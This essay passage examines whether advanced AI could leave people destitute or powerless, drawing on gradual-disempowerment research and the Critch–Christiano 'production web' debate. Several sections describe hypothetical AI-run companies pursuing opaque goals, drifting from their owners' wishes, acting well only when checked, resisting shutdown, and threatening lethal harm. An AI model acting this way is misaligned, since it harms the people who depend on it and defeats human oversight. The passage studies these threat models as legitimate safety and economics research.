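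Government payments can themselves weaken voters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government needs its citizens' cooperation when it mainly taxes them, but gains economic power over them when it provides most of their income. An official who can cut off a family's only income can demand a great deal from them, including that they not criticize the government.

Existing welfare states give some reason for hope. They pay for the care of 90-year-olds who will never work again, which a government interested only in future taxes would not do. Voters support this spending partly out of concern for others and partly because they expect to grow old themselves or have elderly parents. But these programs developed in countries where most adults work and taxes on that work fund much of the spending, so pensioners have never had to rely on a government that didn't need any of its people.

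Voting, protest, rebellion and most of what sustains a welfare state depend on people keeping some leverage over the government, but altruism doesn't, because a donor can help people who have no power. Several participants in the forum discussions thought it likely that at least some of the people who controlled AI would care about everyone else and give up a tiny part of their wealth to prevent mass death.

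Whether a few donors would be enough depends on how rich the world gets and how much necessities cost. If world income grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, donors who received 1% of that income would have to give away 23% of their share to provide everyone with $10 a day. If it grew only tenfold, they would need more than twice their share. If the price of necessities rose in proportion to output, donors would need 23% of the world's income however much it grew.

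Critics in the discussion answered that power tends to make people callous, especially toward outsiders. One described a slow decline in which public payments buy less and less, people lose hope and have fewer children, and the owners always act within their rights. Others thought that generous owners might lose out to ruthless ones, or might save humanity in something like a nature reserve, where people would be fed and housed but have no say in how they lived.

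Present-day poverty suggests that governments won't necessarily support people just because it would cost little. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Paying each of them the full $3 would cost roughly 0.4% of world output at purchasing power parity, and neither governments nor private donors have done it. Extreme poverty has fallen enormously since 1990, but mainly because poor people earned more, which they could not do if the poverty argument is right.

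### People in countries without an AI industry

A vote protects people only in the country where they can cast it. If AI companies pay their taxes in the United States or China, an unemployed person in Malawi has no vote on how either government spends the money. Irwin and colleagues use "Compute North" for the few countries that have most of the advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent computing from them. They add that multinational companies can move profits to countries with low taxes, so even governments of countries that use AI heavily may collect little.

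Growth is already uneven across countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that demand for AI is helping countries in the technology supply chain, while war is hurting energy importers and vulnerable economies. Three months later, Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reported that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening the divide. A few large economies produce most of the world's output in any year, so the 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds.

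If the US government collected all the taxes on AI profits, American voters would have to approve using them to support the rest of the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so supporting everyone at the same level would cost more than 20 times as much as supporting Americans alone. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%.

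That level of generosity might be enough in a very rich world. If output grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, 0.33% of donor countries' income would provide everyone with $10 a day, as long as those countries earned at least 70% of the world's income. But if the cost of necessities rose as much as output, the same share would cover at most 14 cents of every $10 needed.

A government can support people generously but largely limit that support to citizens. Migrants do most of the work in the Gulf states of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but they receive few of the benefits that citizens do, and many have to leave if they lose their jobs. People in countries without AI companies would have an even weaker claim to support from the countries with these companies, since they would neither live nor work there.

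Countries without AI companies could still have land, sunlight or minerals to sell to the machine economy. Congo, for example, produces most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in many batteries. These sales could bring in a lot of money, but they would turn more governments into rentiers, often in places with weak courts and no secure democracy. Research on oil suggests that the money is most likely to end up with a small elite in such places.

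Hundreds of millions of small farmers in Africa and Asia might be safer at first, because they grow much of their own food and so depend less on wages. But many hold their land by custom, without a title deed. If a company offered the government a high rent to cover that land with solar panels, the farmers might have no legal way to refuse.

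## How poverty relates to gradual disempowerment

A farmer who loses a field to solar panels and has no way to object becomes both poorer and less powerful. But one loss can happen without the other. For example, a landowner who gets rich by leasing fields to the machine economy may have no more say over that economy than the farmer does.

Poverty is one way gradual disempowerment could end. In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence in all three at once.

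### Institutions that no longer need people

People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on their work. A café customer can buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customer can pay for it because they earn money from their own work. None of the suppliers has to care whether the customer is happy. Most companies do well by producing what people want, because households do most of the spending. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies lose much of their reason to produce coffee instead of computer chips.

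States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs and customs as well as art and media, depends on people to spread it. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be, because a sect that persuades all its members to starve themselves soon has no members left. But AI systems can already write songs and essays and talk with people, and they may increasingly pass ideas to one another. An ideology hostile to people could then keep spreading after the people it harms have died.

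Today, a government can restrain a harmful industry, and angry voters can replace the government. If all three systems stop depending on people at the same time, none of them can reliably check the others. This can happen without any AI seeking power. A firm replaces its clerks with AI because a competitor has done so, and students decide against accounting because the job may soon disappear. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use AI.

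### Three routes to poverty

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *absolute disempowerment* for a situation in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. They describe three ways this could happen.

The third step of the poverty argument is that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A large enough income would solve this problem, since a family could still pay the rent.

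The economy could also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, and then money might not help. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run, however much insulin it makes, and supplies a million diabetics at $100 each. If half of them can no longer pay, the factory has to charge the rest $200. Some of them can't afford that either, so the price rises again, and eventually the owner sells the site to a chipmaker. Diabetics who still have money then can't buy insulin at any price, and a cash benefit that starts after the factory closes comes too late.

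Kulveit and colleagues expect such shortages to develop gradually and unevenly, starting with goods that take many resources to make. Meanwhile, anything that consists mainly of thinking could be almost free. A family might have unlimited films and private tutoring on a phone but be unable to afford heating.

Finally, people could no longer take part in economic decisions because markets move too fast for them and have become too complex to understand. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, whose food and shelter come from systems they neither understand nor influence. Since the cattle are still fed, the comparison shows that exclusion from decisions makes people powerless but makes them poor only if the supply of food and shelter stops.

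Poverty and gradual disempowerment are different outcomes, though they are easy to conflate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities, and describes the consequence as a loss of autonomy. A generous benefit could fix the poverty in this scenario without restoring people's autonomy.

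### Four combinations of wealth and influence

All four combinations of wealth and influence already exist among people.

| | People have a real say in government | People have little say |
|---|---|---|
| Most can afford necessities | Rich and influential: Norwegians | Rich without influence: Qatari citizens |
| Many cannot | Poor with the vote: Malawians | Poor and powerless: Equatorial Guineans |

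With AI, people would stay rich and influential if they kept both a large share of the capital and control of their governments.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for people being rich but lacking influence. Incomes rise and public services improve, but more and more of the economy serves AI operations, such as vast computing centers that do nothing people care about. People can let AI make decisions and still keep their influence. For example, a retiree whose pension fund is managed by an AI has influence as long as the retiree can change the AI's instructions or replace it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

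Malawi's voters removed a sitting president in 2020 and another in 2025, yet most of them remain very poor. Democracy and widespread poverty can coexist there because the government has little to tax. That combination would be much less stable in a country full of profitable AI companies, because a hungry majority could vote to tax them. If voters in such a country stayed destitute, the most likely reason would be that elections no longer decided much. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes one way this could happen, in which robots become legal persons and humans end up as a minority of the electorate.

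People who are both poor and powerless have the least chance of recovering, because they cannot buy influence or use it to obtain money.

These categories can also apply to only some people. For example, if a thousand owners made every important decision, humanity as a whole would still have influence, even though nearly everyone would have lost theirs.

### Power over people and power to do things

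In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power over* people is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions, such as finding food and shelter or building a good life. Illegitimate power over somebody always comes at that person's expense, but someone can gain power to do things without making others worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and options, and the patients gain too.

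AI can therefore gain power without people losing it. Whether people lose power depends partly on how AI systems get their resources. A better mining method can leave more metal for everybody, but buying up the only cheap land leaves less for others. The computing company that buys the family's apartment building needs only the site, not control over the family, but the family loses its home as a side effect.

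Bales uses *incapacitation* to mean people's loss of the ability to build a decent life. Destitution is one example. People can become destitute without anyone controlling them, so destitution is possible in a wider range of circumstances than control is. An AI has reason to control people only if it is strong enough to do so and they are still useful or dangerous to it, but it could compete with them for land even if they were neither useful nor dangerous.

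Bales writes about AI that actively seeks power, and thinks severe incapacitation is most plausible if some systems have goals so broad that more resources always help, but considers the case for expecting such goals speculative. Bales adds in a footnote that many systems each taking a little could together leave people without what they need, as locusts strip a field. This is closer to the poverty argument, in which thousands of firms keep reinvesting and no single machine needs such broad goals.

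### How each loss can cause the other

Poverty can make people powerless because much of their influence depends on their work or their spending. Workers whom nobody needs can't exert pressure by striking, and households without money can't boycott a company. The firms that replaced them have more money for lobbying and media, which they can use to win rules that make replacing people easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a possible feedback loop, in which economic power turns into political power and human interests count for less in later decisions. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry similarly used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

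Powerlessness can make people poor because property and public benefits both need political protection. A benefit can replace a lost wage, but it also makes people depend on the state just when the state needs them less. In an online discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors compared people in this position to pensioners, who might starve if they lost their pensions.

People can also lose influence over what the economy produces while they still have paid jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well.

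A feedback loop doesn't have to end in collapse. Suppose people lose 10% of their income, which weakens them politically and costs them a further fraction g of what they have just lost. That loss weakens them again, and so on. In the end,

total loss = initial loss / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the total loss is 20% of their income. If g is 0.9, they lose everything. But if people respond to each loss by winning some of it back, g is negative. At −0.5, the total loss is less than 7%. Kulveit and colleagues describe many such loops without estimating how strong they are, and they list tipping points among the questions that need research.

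### Whether AI or a few people would end up with the power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agrees that people will stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole will lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he reasons that if AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, they may multiply until each earns only enough to pay for its own computing, with nothing left to save. Governments could also tax what AIs earn.

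Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies would lose control. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and could agree to limit their competition. Davidson guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power despite well-aligned AI than to suffer a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

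This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity would lose control, but it hardly affects the poverty argument. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital that provides the income, and a family without property would be just as hungry if humans kept all the power.

Kulveit replied in the discussion below Davidson's notes that formal ownership and authority don't guarantee control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has a real say in how the government spends the money. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another author of the paper, also uses the example of monarchs who became figureheads.

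One commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. The monarchy is therefore weak evidence that people can gradually lose power without a fight, but it does show that a family can lose nearly all its power and stay very rich.

Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that everyone would have a strong reason to stop it if everyone were in danger. This argument is more reassuring about poverty than about losing influence, because people notice hunger sooner than they notice that their opinions count for less. But the first people to go hungry might be a minority, or live in another country, and those with the power to help might not feel threatened.

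Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, partly because they needed them. If a government didn't need its citizens, its mistakes or cruelty could do far more damage.

### Resistance

Some critics think the gradual scenario leaves out people's ability to fight back. In August 2026, Jedlička argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the formula, this amounts to assuming that g is positive.

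Jedlička expects displaced workers to organize, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many who lose work to AI will be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than workers displaced by earlier automation. Outcomes could also differ between countries, since the European Union's stronger social protections might help it absorb job losses better than the United States.

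But resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that some countries may still end up much as they do in the gradual scenarios.

The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal. The writers won limits on AI because studios couldn't make most of their shows without them, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs wouldn't disrupt anything. A country that restricts AI early may also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be those in which people have the least influence.

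### What economic models take for granted

In the February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit also criticizes the economic models behind many forecasts of wealth and poverty, arguing that most of them assume the political world will stay as it is. Property is secure only while a state enforces it, so a model that assumes secure property also assumes a good deal about who will hold power.

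AGI could also break other common assumptions, such as that only humans consume or that people's preferences are fairly stable. Highly capable AIs might change what people want as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants. Kulveit calculates that if a forecast depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%.

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions are not independent and a forecast can still be right if some of them are false. Some economists have also dropped these assumptions. Korinek, for example, models machines that own property and use resources for their own upkeep. But an economist who commented on the essay largely agreed with it, and said journals are reluctant to publish papers with unfamiliar assumptions.

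The criticism applies to pessimists as well as optimists, because landlords need courts to evict families just as shareholders need them to protect their dividends. The poverty argument doesn't cover what might happen if property law broke down. AIs or a dictator might take people's savings, or a hungry majority might seize the data centers.

### The comparison with aristocrats

Barnett thinks people could lose relative power peacefully without being harmed. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats' share of power shrank, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, and most other people gained. People and AIs could likewise gain by trading with each other. Barnett adds that AIs may deserve moral consideration, in which case their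 gains would count too.

Barnett had made a longer version of this argument in a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, where other readers disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats' heirs. One thought the heirs were still very rich on average. Another replied that this is true only of the few families that kept their titles and estates. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, and most of their descendants can't live on rent from land. But they are not destitute, because they can work for a living, which people could no longer do if wages collapsed.

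A smaller share of income is harmless only if the economy grows fast enough to make up for it and necessities don't become too expensive. Suppose trade with AIs makes the economy grow 1,000-fold while people's share of all income falls from 90% to 1%. Their income still rises about 11-fold. But if food becomes 20 times as expensive, they can buy only a little over half as much of it as before, even though the world is far richer.

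People who own nothing are also more like Britain's hand-loom weavers than like aristocrats, because aristocrats had land, while the weavers lived by work that machines came to do more cheaply. Between about 1805 and 1830, the weavers' wages fell by more than half, and many went hungry while the country as a whole grew richer.

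## Whether AI that leaves people destitute can count as aligned

AI could leave people destitute and still be aligned in the narrow sense of trying to do what its owner wants. Similarly, the power looms that ruined the hand-loom weavers worked as their owners wanted. But some AI researchers doubt that a whole economy could come to work against people unless many AIs were also failing their own owners. The fullest debate about this took place in 2021, in the comments on a set of short stories by Andrew Critch.

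### The production web

The stories appear in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In each, automated companies gradually make the Earth unlivable for people, though no single person or AI is to blame. Critch calls the network of companies the *production web*.

In the first version, technology companies sell software that can manage a business by analyzing its cash flow, messages and working relationships. Managers find it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to almost every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another because they can negotiate faster than people. With robots that can build almost anything, they soon need nothing from companies outside the group. Within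 a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

At first people benefit enormously, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the companies from lawsuits, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Eventually they use up or ruin resources that people need and machines don't,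 including farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air.

Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. Countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. In the fastest version, which takes a year or two, organizations run by software give away so many houses and so much food that nearly everybody welcomes them. The organizations then start covering the planet with factories that build more factories.

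The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would achieve little if a competitor then took its customers.

One reader who admired the stories thought they portrayed the economy as too efficient. Large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers sometimes resist automation. This could slow the change and give people time to respond, but competition would still push in the same direction.

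Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) had already described a similar economy. His example starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent wants to drive a child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, raising its profits each time. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the company sells its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing even though nobody wants anything it makes.

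Alexander also gives a reason to doubt that this could happen. The first company has to sell to people, and each later one sells to people or to an earlier company, so every company should ultimately exist because some person wants something. Similarly, one company may own another, but if only people and companies can own shares, the final owners are people, as "stockholders of last resort". Alexander suggests that governments or charities could give every citizen a few shares.

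But the connection to people could still break by accident. A company that makes mining robots out of steel and a company that uses the robots to mine more steel could keep trading with each other forever, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. Small errors could also compound along a chain of companies. If each of 100 companies carried out 99% of what the one before it wanted, the last would carry out only about 37% of what people wanted. Alexander did not expect this future, mainly because a superintelligent AI would probably change the world before such an economy had time to form.

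### Whether the companies are misaligned

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano replied to Critch that the companies in the story are misaligned. The story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned to produce profitable business practices. Christiano read this as explicitly saying that the companies' goals differ from their shareholders'.

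Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, save and invest as much as they could, and an aligned company would do the same. But competition doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds. Shareholders want money they can spend, or at least food and air, and the story gives no reason why companies built to benefit them would stop doing so.

Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even today, because managers try to raise the share price, which is not the same as making shareholders better off. A higher share price does little for a shareholder made ill by the company's pollution. Alexander had described an extreme case, in which a company kills its own shareholders because its goal is to maximize "shareholder value" and nobody told it to keep them alive. That would be misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the AI follows the wording of its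 goal and ignores what the owners meant.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating nearly aligned systems as perfectly aligned is dangerous. A company that makes a million decisions, each of which preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about, could end up preserving almost none of it, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10^−44.

This calculation assumes that the errors multiply and nobody corrects them. A chief executive that is trying to help would look for its own mistakes, as a navigator regularly rechecks a ship's position. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but thought the companies in the story were not even approximately aligned.

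Davidson doubts much of the case for gradual disempowerment but takes this middle ground more seriously than the rest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that a threat from AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power is distinct and worth some consideration, though Davidson is not convinced that it is plausible.

### An automated chief executive, decision by decision

To settle what "aligned" meant, Christiano asked Critch what an aligned chief executive would do as its company stopped benefiting people. Critch answered in general terms, which are easier to follow with an example, such as a company that makes fertilizer from natural gas.

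At the start, the board meets the automated chief executive regularly and corrects its plans. The executive proposes closing a plant that supplies small farms, because a data center would pay more for the gas. The board refuses and keeps the plant open.

Competitors make such decisions in minutes, and the company starts losing business while its AI chief executive waits for the next board meeting. The board tells the AI to stop waiting. The AI warns that more of its decisions will then go against the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Critch considers the AI highly aligned at this point, because it gave an honest warning and then followed an instruction.

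Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI that keeps its owners content with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. If it behaves well only when somebody checks, or won't hand back property when its owner asks, it is misaligned. An aligned chief executive would know without a meeting that the board wanted the plant to stay open.

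The chief executive now closes the plant and sells the gas, because a competitor is about to make the same offer to the data center. Its board regrets this, as do the boards of other fertilizer companies, which are closing plants for the same reason. Each board would gladly slow down if the others did, but none can afford to do it alone, and competition law may forbid them to agree on it. Critch calls this a failure to bargain. It can happen even when every chief executive obeys its board.

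Christiano agreed that aligned AIs aren't automatically good at bargaining, but thought they would at least try. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where the industry was heading and ask for help in stopping it. Kosoy added that people could ask their aligned AIs to design better ways of cooperating. Even an AI that is poor at cooperating has a reason to change itself if it thinks others might do the same.

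In Critch's account, the companies learn to make deals, but mainly about simple goals such as producing more. Protecting human values is harder to put into a contract. Each board lets its company drift a little further from those values while wishing the others would stop.

Finally food runs short, but the companies can still find gas, build factories and supply one another with electricity. Christiano asked why they wouldn't put the same effort into getting food for their shareholders. Critch replied that by then the companies are much less aligned than they were at the start.

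In this reply, Critch gives up much of the original claim, because companies that let their shareholders starve are no longer aligned with them. He still makes an important point about the cause, which is that boards may sacrifice alignment to stay competitive. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate for a newsletter, concluded that the story depends on both misalignment and a lack of coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if either were much less severe.

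Christiano's test covers only whether shareholders can eat, so the debate leaves out most of the people the poverty argument is about. In a shortage, an AI chief executive that passed the test would secure food for shareholders, perhaps by outbidding tenants for the last farmland. Better alignment with shareholders would then make other people hungrier.

Christiano came close to this point elsewhere in the exchange, when Critch said that many workers already feel used by their employers. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serves owners, managers and highly skilled workers better than the typical worker. He considered that an important complaint, but a different one from companies failing their shareholders. The complaint about how the economy serves typical workers matters most to a family without shares.

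### How much companies gain by ignoring people

Whether boards would have to give up alignment depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep serving people. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is so small that competitive pressure wouldn't matter. He cites an estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman that compares two civilizations spreading through space, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand.

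Shulman argued that the civilization that wants happy lives could expand almost as fast, because its probes could wait to create those lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, the probes would only have to carry the instruction to create them, which might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow it down by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

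This estimate is of little use for understanding poverty because it depends on waiting. A civilization can wait billions of years to create happy lives, but people who are already alive need to eat every day. What matters to them is how much a company or country loses by supporting people while it competes.

Christiano also calculated that in an economy where the average person saves 99% of their returns, somebody who saves 95% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. With continuous compounding, the loss is closer to a third, and the person still ends up almost 7,000 times as rich. Taxes usually move far more money than this from savers to spenders. But somebody who has to spend all their returns on food and rent would be no richer and have a ten-thousandth of their former share.

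Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, and was more worried about the early years, when small advantages can decide who survives. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on growth spreads in one of them. That country becomes more productive, and by the time it threatens the other, its leaders can no longer control the new culture. The other country adopts the same culture to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm anyone into negotiating.

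Christiano asked why people who care only about growth would win against people who care about human welfare and still invest for the future. Critch answered that simple, shared goals make cooperation easier. Christiano then gave the example of companies in the United States and China that make the same product. They would all produce more if they shared their inventions, but a company that gave its inventions away would lose money, so competition would drive it out of business. Critch replied that two companies could still make deals that benefited both, but he didn't explain why they would be better at making such deals than the two governments.

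Some of the disagreement comes from failing to separate the expense of supporting people from the delay caused by supervising AI. Supporting shareholders, or even everybody, may take a small part of output. Supervising an AI takes time, and this could matter much more. Suppose a company without human supervision grows by 30% a year. If supervision slows its competitor's growth to 29%, the unsupervised company is only 17% larger after 20 years. If supervision slows it to 20%, the unsupervised company is five times as large. Shulman's and Christiano's estimates make the expense of supporting people look small, but they don't measure the delay from supervision, which would be small only if people could trust an AI without checking it.

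The same disagreement came up again in 2025, in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. One participant imagined two teams of people and AIs, in which one team asks its AI for as much power as possible and the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. The participant argued that the team without the condition should win. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if alignment has been solved, the condition puts a team at almost no disadvantage, because its AI can pursue power just as effectively and let people decide later what to do with it.

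Greenblatt expects aligning AI to put a company at a serious disadvantage only if alignment has not been solved, and only once. Suppose a careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its competitor to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. Without a delay, it wins half the time. If it spends a month on alignment, it stays ahead in only a third of cases, and if the work succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with an aligned AI is one in six. If companies faced that disadvantage again with each new generation of AI, careful ones would soon disappear.

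### Copying a competitor's strategy

Greenblatt's reply relies on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano applies similar reasoning to the future of the economy. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and AIs with other aims control 1%. People with aligned AIs could copy any strategy the other AIs use to gain influence, so people should still end up with about 99% of the influence.

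If this is right, nobody has to give up human values to compete. When a competitor builds factories in the desert and reinvests all the profits, an aligned AI can do the same for its owner, who can decide later how to spend the money.

However, copying a strategy only preserves the share of resources a person already has. A family with no AI and no capital has a share of zero, and even the best investment strategy would keep it there. If the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of everything and everyone copies the winning strategy perfectly, the richest tenth will still own three-quarters of a much larger economy. The assumption is about whether humanity as a whole can keep its resources, so it could be true while most people were destitute.

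Investing through an AI works badly for people who have very little, because they have to spend their savings on food. A small investor may only be able to afford an AI much less capable than the one a large fund uses, and some strategies, such as building a power plant, require a minimum investment. These people could lose even the small share they started with.

Even rich people could not copy every strategy an AI might use. An AI doesn't breathe, so it could threaten to poison the air or take other risks that could kill its human competitors, who could not safely do the same. If aligned AI turned out to be slower or less capable than other AI, people would also lack an aligned AI as good as the ones they were competing against.

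### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

Shulman also argued in 2021 that aligned AIs would warn people before a disaster. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. If AI advisers told these governments truthfully that uncontrolled competition would kill everyone, the governments would have the power and a strong reason to stop it. Shulman compared this to how the same governments have avoided nuclear war, and thought that AIs that honestly try to help their users would eliminate most of the risk in Critch's stories.

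Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control of technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Another participant worried that leaders might hand military decisions to AIs that were bad at making them, because those AIs were good at so much else. The AIs could then give bad advice in good faith. Shulman doubted that anyone would delegate so much to systems that couldn't foresee such an obvious danger.

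In 2025, Greenblatt applied the argument about advisers to companies and governments. People who control an organization will ask their AIs what would happen under different ways of running it, and will reject any that the AIs say would leave them with no power. This works even if shareholders, board members and officials aren't generous and don't cooperate with one another, because each wants to keep their own power. Greenblatt expected some people to grab power by deceiving others, but didn't expect the most powerful people to fail to seek advice and then be deceived by their own organizations.

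Kulveit replied that even chief executives and prime ministers have less control than this suggests. They partly serve the organizations they lead, often without noticing, in exchange for money and status. An adviser that answers to the government might also tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform, but refuse to help bring it about.

One of Kulveit's co-authors told another critic that much of the harm would come from competition between many companies. If a company does something harmful because all its competitors do it too, the harm will continue elsewhere even if its chief executive closes the department responsible. The critic was not persuaded, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for its AIs. Competition between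 companies doesn't explain why voters couldn't solve the problem, even if no single company could.

Duvenaud accepted that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address, but replied that even perfectly aligned personal AIs might not be able to solve problems that require everyone to act together. Several small states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree. The diplomats might race to make binding threats, or a weaker state might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing its power later. Duvenaud was unsure, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter. If coordination is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they could see the danger and still fail to avoid it.

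Duvenaud compared people in this situation to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some humans in the city faithfully represent the monkeys, but other people and organizations care only about their own growth. The monkeys' representatives get richer more slowly than the others and lose influence. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually, even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

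This is close to the poverty argument, except that many of the humans in the city don't work for any monkey. If every human had a monkey owner, the city's profits would go to monkeys, though perhaps only to a few. So the comparison fits a world with many independent AIs better than one where every AI serves a person.

Other writers think organizations would have better AI representation than individuals. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a company's AIs can share information and follow one plan, while personal AIs serve millions of people who want different things. Companies and states could then gain influence faster than individuals, even if each personal AI is as capable as each company AI. A commenter on this subject added that rich people can afford faster and more numerous AIs, and that reckless people can let theirs act with less supervision.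 In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud likewise says that perfectly loyal personal AIs would not stop ordinary competition from becoming a race to the bottom.

Advisers would be much less useful against poverty than against extinction. A leader who learns that everyone is going to die has a selfish reason to act, but a landlord who learns that a tenant will go hungry may not have one. The family's own adviser could truthfully warn them two years ahead that they would lose the apartment and tell them to buy land, but they would have no money to buy it.

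### Three meanings of "aligned"

People in these debates use "aligned" in at least three senses: an AI may obey its owner, share human values or serve everyone. A landlord's AI that evicts a family could be aligned in one sense but not in another.

The AI clearly obeys its owner, the landlord, if the landlord knows all the consequences and still wants the family out. Kosoy and Christiano used this sense of "aligned" when they asked whether the companies served their shareholders. It is also the easiest sense to test, because the landlord can say whether the AI did the right thing.

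Sharing human values might not stop an AI from making children homeless. Human landlords have those values, and they evict families every day. Most people care more about their own income and relatives than about strangers, so an AI that copied their values accurately could evict families too. To rule this out, its makers would have to give it only the kinder human values, and landlords might then prefer a different AI.

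Only an AI that served everyone would have to weigh the family's need for a home against the landlord's income. Kosoy pointed out that aligning one AI with several users is a separate technical problem, because somebody has to decide how to balance their goals. It is also a political problem, because people disagree about how much a tenant's needs should count against an owner's rights.

"Everyone" might also include minds that aren't human. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud suggests that the resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, whom many people might find more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping humans alive could then seem like an "irresponsible use of resources". An AI that tried to serve all minds equally could reach this conclusion out of concern for others, and people could still lose the land they need for food.

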